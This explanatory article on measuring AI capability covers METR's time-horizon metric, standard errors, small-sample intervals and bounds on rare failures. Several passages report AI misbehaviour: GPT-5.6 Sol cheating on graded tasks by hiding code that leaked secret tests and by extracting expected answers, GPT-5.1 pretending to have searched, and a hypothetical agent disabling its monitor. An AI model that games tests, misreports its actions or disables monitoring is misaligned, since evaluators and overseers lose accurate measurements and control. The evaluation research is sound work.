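METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

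The researchers began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

They then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no human times, including 21 of the original tasks.

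Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a standalone task, rather than 16 times.

Finally, the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

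chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

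For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 20%. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its estimated horizon therefore depends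 heavily on which tasks of that length are in the suite.

### A few long tasks decide the result

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. Because METR chose a targeted sample without precisely defining the population, nobody can say which of GPT-5's two figures is closer to the truth.

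The suite also has few tasks of the lengths that matter most for new models. The post *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original data took between one and four hours, the range that decided the results for 2025's leading models. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

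The estimated lengths can be far off. In a March analysis, METR (2026) judged that about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task labelled 16 hours could easily take four. The tasks with the longest labels are especially likely to be overestimated, because overestimation helped put them at the top. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction METR tried would cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

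In the same analysis, a few tasks had a large effect on the estimated horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. A handful of RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of the difference, including one on which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Public tasks can end up in training data, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorized answers. METR suspects that the new model is just unusually good at this type of problem. If so, the 12-hour figure partly depends on how many such problems the suite contains.

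A suite can locate a model's 50% point only if it includes both tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which left little to limit the estimate of its time horizon from above. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with this suite.

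With so few hard tasks, the choice of curve also matters more. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a term that penalized steep curves. A strong model succeeds on nearly all the shorter tasks, so its curve stays high over them. If the curve then falls too gently, it reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the model's horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

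Failures on easy tasks can distort the result in the same way. METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed on a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now fall more steeply. METR still considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

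METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its results. The intervals show how much the horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. Neither resampling nor reweighting can show the effect of a kind of work that the suite leaves out.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

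### What to do with a run in which the model cheated

Models can also pass automatically graded tasks without doing the work. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

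The estimated horizon depends mostly on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the runs as failures is reasonable, since the model didn't do what the task required. But it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for software engineering when it has shown skill at finding loopholes. That skill is worrying, but the horizon isn't meant to measure it.

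Discarding the runs changes the sample. It left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the estimate came from the remaining tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may have caused some of the cheating.

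### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work rarely has automatic scoring and often involves other people or AI agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of such differences to argue that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

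Automatic grading can overstate a model's ability by excluding work whose quality is a matter of judgment, which may be harder for models, and by favouring the kind of task that models have practised most. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers. They can use almost any task that a program can grade. In a list of the method's limitations by one of its main authors, METR (2026) concedes that avoiding this bias entirely would mean building more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training.

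Kwa and colleagues at METR rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon more than it slows its growth. The comparison is limited because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

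METR also tested models on a small set of real jobs from its own codebase. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these jobs than the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell below those based on the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon on METR's scale could therefore correspond to a job that takes an experienced insider 7 to 24 minutes. METR advises readers to interpret the horizon as the time needed by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

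Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on seeing the screen. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests on it.

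Human time predicts AI success well across METR's full range of tasks, from seconds to many hours, and accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates in the original study. Some critics reject it as a measure of difficulty altogether. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises how METR constructed its problems but calls the premise of the graph flawed. The relation between human time and success is weaker over narrower ranges. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. These results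 support using the horizon to compare models that are far apart, but not treating every doubling as equal progress.

Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An average success rate for "AI research" could therefore fall anywhere between 25% and 79%, depending on the mix of these three kinds of work.

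In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. These estimates are inferred from models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, not measured directly.

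Part of this gap probably comes from measuring human time differently. If the companies' task lengths assume researchers who know the code, METR's 5- to 18-fold ratio would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference in measured human time and argues that the gap is too large for this to explain. A real shortfall on everyday research remains, though its size is uncertain. The companies' data are also not a random sample of research, because researchers decide which tasks to give to an agent.

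METR's November update includes work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they illustrate why a forecaster can't assume that success on clean tasks carries over to the parts of research that a program can't grade.

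### When an unrepresentative sample is better

A representative sample will seldom include rare but dangerous tasks. Suppose a company gives AI agents a million jobs a year, and 50 of those jobs would give an agent an opportunity to disable the software that monitors it. A random sample of 500 jobs has about a 2.5% chance of including any of those 50.

The company would do better to write 100 realistic versions of the dangerous job. If the agent disables the monitor in 30 of them, the company knows it has a hazard to deal with. The average over all jobs is irrelevant to that decision, and a model with a lower average could be more dangerous. The company can still report a correct overall success rate if it tests ordinary jobs separately and weights each group by its true share of jobs, which is 0.005% for the dangerous ones. The rate would be wrong only if the company pooled the two groups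 and reported the raw average.

Whether a test's tasks are representative depends on the test's purpose. Most tasks in METR's suite involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the suite is a bad sample of human jobs in general. But METR is especially concerned about AI systems that could automate AI research, and for that purpose testing time is better spent on machine learning than on bookkeeping.

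Test makers also choose unrepresentative items to track progress. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of some benchmarks, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, kept questions that the best models of the time got wrong. This leaves plenty of room for later models to improve, but it biases comparisons with people because the questions were selected using only models' failures. METR's tasks may have a milder version of this bias, since the group mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but later models might within a year or two.

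Deliberate selection works only for dangers that someone has thought of, so part of the testing budget should go to a broad range of ordinary work. That can be expensive. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, because a narrower set could miss the type of task the model fails at in actual use.

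## Sampling error: how many items and runs a score needs

Three hundred diverse tasks are expensive to build and run, so an evaluator needs to know how precise a score they give. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the average over many repeats of the test with new items of the same kind. Many evaluators calculate it with formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, took from survey statistics and experiment design. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also proposed that developers publish a standard error with every score, when most of them just printed the highest score in bold.

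### Chance in the items and chance in the answers

A score varies by chance because some items are easier for the model than others, and a different draw would have contained a different mixture. It also varies because the model may answer the same item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. For n items with K runs each:

variance of the score = (variance between items + variance within items / K) / n

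The standard error is the square root of this variance. Extra items shrink both parts, but extra runs shrink only the variance within items. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, which makes the variance 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them. That gives these standard errors:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
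| 500 items, 1 run each | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 500 items, 4 runs each | 2,000 | 1.6 points |
| 500 items, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 items, 1 run each | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

An evaluator who runs 500 items four times and treats the results as 2,000 independent answers will report a standard error of 1.1 points when the correct figure is 1.6.

If the claim is only about those 500 items, the variance between them doesn't contribute to the standard error. The standard error is then 1.8 points with one run each, and enough runs can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that the relative sizes of the variation between items and between runs differ from test to test. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. The models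 answered any given question more consistently in the table set, but their success varied more from one table question to another. More runs would therefore reduce the error more for the fallacy score, and more questions would reduce it more for the table score.

Some evaluators try to remove randomness from a model's outputs by turning down its temperature, the setting that controls it. Miller advises against this. On true-or-false questions, it turns a 60% chance of a right answer into 100% and a 40% chance into 0%. In his example, this triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run before the change. The score is therefore no more precise than before, and extra runs can no longer make it more precise. For questions with very short answers, a better method is to use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the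 score.

### Comparing two models

When each item has one run and a mark of right or wrong, the standard error depends only on the score p and the number of items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which in this case gives 45.6% to 54.4%. If evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

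Suppose model A solves 375 of 500 items (75%) and model B solves 350 (70%). If the evaluator knows only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points. The lead could be chance. But both models took the same test, and models tend to find the same items hard. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each item:

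standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. Suppose A alone solved 60 items, B alone solved 35, and they agreed on the other 405. Then r is 0.53, and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. The interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the same data show that A is better at this kind of item.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. He calculates that an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 969 questions. But the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, which reduces the number to about 730. Both figures assume no randomness between runs. With a single right-or-wrong answer per item, the same formula gives about 3,600, so his recommended minimum of 1,000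 questions for new benchmarks is, if anything, on the low side.

### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume independent items, but many benchmarks take several items from one source. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss all five questions about it, so the five answers contain less information than answers about five passages would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

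design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. ρ is 0 if items in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a model always passes or fails them together. For 500 items in groups of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. At a score of 50%, the standard error rises by a factor of √3, from 2.2 to 3.9 points, so the 500 items give the same precision as about 167 independent ones.

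In results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading comprehension test. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. It barely changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked whether evaluators can predict this loss before running a test. GSM-Symbolic generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. On this benchmark, one small mathematics model's scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

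Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on other questions. With that value, the simple formula predicted that scores on the concentrated test would be 2.8 times as variable as scores on the 100-template test, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template test used a large share of a small pool, which made its scores unusually stable. Allowing for the size of the pool raised the prediction to 3.49. Programming tasks from the same project were much less alike, with ρ only about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random. Public results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical new system.

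With very few groups, an evaluator can't use the test's own results to estimate the loss, even with the bootstrap, the resampling method METR uses for its intervals. When Qiu resampled whole projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects and never with one.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Some tests are too long or expensive to run more than a few times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint.

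The usual interval is unreliable for samples as small as ten attempts. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a 95% interval calculated this way from ten attempts contains that rate only 84% of the time. If the model passes or fails every attempt, the interval shrinks to a single point, as though the result were certain.

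Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, raise this objection to Miller's approach. In their simulations, normal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of items but note that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds. Miller's correction for grouped items also failed on small samples.

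Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, whose coverage stays close to 95% in small samples, or Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about likely success rates. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true rates from the distribution it assumes. The Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the normal method when they tried other distributions. A third option, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

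| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | 29.6% to 90.4% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 6.7% to 65.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% |

Fisher's exact test, which compares the two checkpoints directly, gives p = 0.37. This means that if the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to bring p below the customary 0.05, since 8 would have given p = 0.07. AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

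The later checkpoint is probably better, although these 20 attempts can't establish by how much. The p-value of 0.37 does not mean that the two are equally good. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian calculation gives a 90% probability that the later checkpoint's rate is higher. The later checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. Epoch AI likewise distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version.

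Small differences between developers' models are even less informative. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figure is 3 in 10. That one additional success brings GPT-5.5 level with the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

A single genuine success can be enough to support a claim about capability. Both Mythos checkpoints can complete this attack under AISI's conditions, which included no active defenders. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single long task, so all 20 attempts were runs of one item, and the intervals cover only the variation between runs. A thousand more attempts would give a precise success rate for this network but no estimate of how the rate varies across networks.

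### Using fewer items

Much of a long test is wasted on items that are far too easy or too hard for the model. Item response theory, a method from psychometrics, estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals its ability. METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* gives the information from an item as P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and only about 0.01 when it is 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 0.3 on the ability scale therefore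 needs about 45 items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, or more than 1,100 that the model solves 99% of the time.

Adaptive testing chooses items during the test. The program gives the model the most informative item for its current ability estimate, scores the answer, updates the estimate and repeats until the standard error is small enough. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues in which 50 questions per benchmark were enough to reach decisions about as accurate as those from full tests.

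The savings depend on knowing the items' difficulties in advance, so evaluators must first run the items on a pilot group of models. Human judgements of difficulty are a poor substitute. NIST estimated difficulties on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the results of 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' labels. The Rasch model also assumes that one ability explains the results and that an item is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. A model that has memorised the answer to a hard item violates the second assumption, and the resulting error matters more in a test of 50 items than in one of 5,000.

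The method also requires local independence, which means that after accounting for ability, one answer must not help predict another. Questions about the same passage often violate this. An adaptive test is also designed to give each model items it solves about half the time, so the raw percentage of correct answers no longer means much.

NIST recommends a related technique, generalized linear mixed models, for analysing complete benchmarks. These models represent differences between items explicitly, which can give narrower intervals for performance on the wider population of questions. The narrower intervals are correct only if the models' added assumptions hold. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST asks them to disclose the model they used.

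### Errors that more items leave in place

Prompt wording can also change a score by chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of variance, alongside items and runs. An evaluator can estimate this variance only by trying several prompts that ask for the same thing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which analyzed 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, also accounted for some models working better with certain scaffolds on particular benchmarks. These pairings can change a ranking even if the models' average performance stays the same.

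Many tests use another language model as the judge, and a judge may favour one system's answers over another's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items does not reduce this error. Suppose judges differ in how much they favour each system, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With a single judge, the smallest detectable difference between two systems is then about 8.3 points, even with a million items. Using nine independent judges lowers this threshold to 2.8 points.

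More judges help only if their preferences differ. If nine judges all favour long answers, their average will too. Standard errors don't measure this or any other bias, including bias from leaked answers, faulty marking and missing kinds of task. The sampling rule can also cause bias. When Qiu gave each eligible SWE-bench project the same chance of selection regardless of its size, scores came out 3 to 4 points too low on average.

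Suppose a model's true success rate is 45%, but leaked answers raise its expected score to 50%. With 500 items, the 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 39% of the time. With 5,000 items, the interval is a third as wide and will almost never contain it.

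## Rare failures and what a clean test rules out

A few hundred items are enough to tell whether a model succeeds 45% or 60% of the time. An evaluator learns much less from them about a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, because the test will almost certainly contain no example of it. The evaluator then has to work out how common the failure could be and still not appear in the test.

### From zero failures to an upper bound

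Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone uses it. One use passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot fails once in a million uses and has a million uses a day, it fails once a day on average. But some days have two or three failures and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one as equal, but the two are close only when the expected number is well below 1.

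After a clean test, an evaluator can run the calculation backwards and look for the failure rate at which n tests would come out clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a thousand tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of thousand-test runs. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n.

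Here is what different true rates would mean for a developer who runs 1,000 tests and then releases the model for a million uses:

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests are clean | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 | 99.995% |
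| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 | 63% |

The clean result is good evidence against 3,000 or more failures, but almost no evidence against ten. The 0.3% is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate may also be zero. The developer would need about 3 million clean tests to lower the limit to one expected failure in a million uses, and about 58 million to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a million uses is at most 5%.

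*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often public test sets would miss a model that gives harmful output to 1 in 1,000 prompts. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, would miss it 73.1% of the time. Cutting that to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts by the rule of three, which the paper credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The largest of the eight sets it reviews has 2,100. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, a 5% chance of a miss takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

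The rule of three also requires independent tests drawn from the population the claim is about. If the 1,000 prompts come in groups of similar ones with a design effect of 3, they give about as much information as 333 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 0.9%. A developer who finds one failure, trains the model on that prompt and then gets a clean result from the same 1,000 prompts can't use the rule, because the model was trained on one of the test prompts.

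Developers' reports don't always give the right n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one selected zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. If a model fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, the 300 failures put an upper bound of about 1% on its average success rate in further attempts at those tasks. But n is only ten for estimating the share of similar tasks it could solve within 30 attempts, so the upper bound on that share is 26%. A bare "0%" is even harder to interpret, because one success in 300 also rounds to 0%.

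### The threshold for discovering a new misbehaviour

The rule of three applies to a failure that the evaluator already knows how to recognise. Williams and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model had developed kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. As part of their study of deployment simulation, they preregistered a prediction about GPT-5.4, meaning that they recorded it before they saw the outcome. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold", which they derived as follows:

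1. They drew a sample of N ≈ 700,000 replies from real traffic after the model's release.
2. They assumed that their audit would discover any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample.
3. They allowed for at most ten new types and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. Dividing the risk equally gives each type a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.
4. They solved for the rate θ at which the chance of fewer than ten occurrences in N replies is exactly 0.5%.

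For rare events in a large sample, that chance depends almost entirely on the expected count, N × θ. It falls to 0.5% when the expected count is 20, so θ = 20/700,000, or about 0.003% (one reply in 35,000). Dividing the risk by ten in the third step is safe even if the types tend to occur together, because the chance of missing at least one type cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

If one occurrence were enough for discovery and there were only one type to find, the rule of three would give a threshold of 3/700,000, or 0.0004%. Requiring ten occurrences and allowing for ten types raises the threshold almost sevenfold.

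The second step assumes perfect recall, meaning that the audit detects every type that occurs ten or more times. The main evidence is that the audit would have detected "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to detect a type, the threshold would rise to 0.01%. No threshold applies to behaviour that the audit can't identify as misconduct.

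The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type of misbehaviour, as predicted. If the audit had perfect recall, this is strong evidence against new misbehaviours above the threshold. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 2,900 times in every 100 million replies.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures wastes information when there are none to count. Two prompts may both produce a refusal, although one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast the worst queries in a deployment much larger than the test:

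1. Draw a set of queries, for example 1,000, from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Find the tail quantiles. The quantile Q(n) is the threshold that only one query in n reaches, so Q(100) marks the top 1% of queries and Q(1,000) the top 0.1%.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
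4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern.

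Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the threshold for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the threshold for the top 0.1% is 1%. The two scores differ by 0.405. On a straight line, the score rises by the same amount with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries, n | −log Q(n) | Score | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
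| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries n multiplies −log Q(n) by two-thirds. The forecast elicitation probability is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000. The real method fits the line to ten points rather than the two used in this example.

All three risk measures introduced earlier can be calculated from this line. The worst-query risk for n queries is Q(n). To get the behaviour frequency, we choose a probability and find the n at which Q(n) reaches it. In the example, Q(n) reaches 50% when n is about 47 million, so one query in 47 million would produce the behaviour at least half the time. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They draw random queries, using measured probabilities for the bulk of the distribution and forecasts for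 the tail, and calculate the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour. In the example, the top 100 of 10,000 queries alone give a chance of roughly one in three, although the worst of them has an elicitation probability of only 4.6%.

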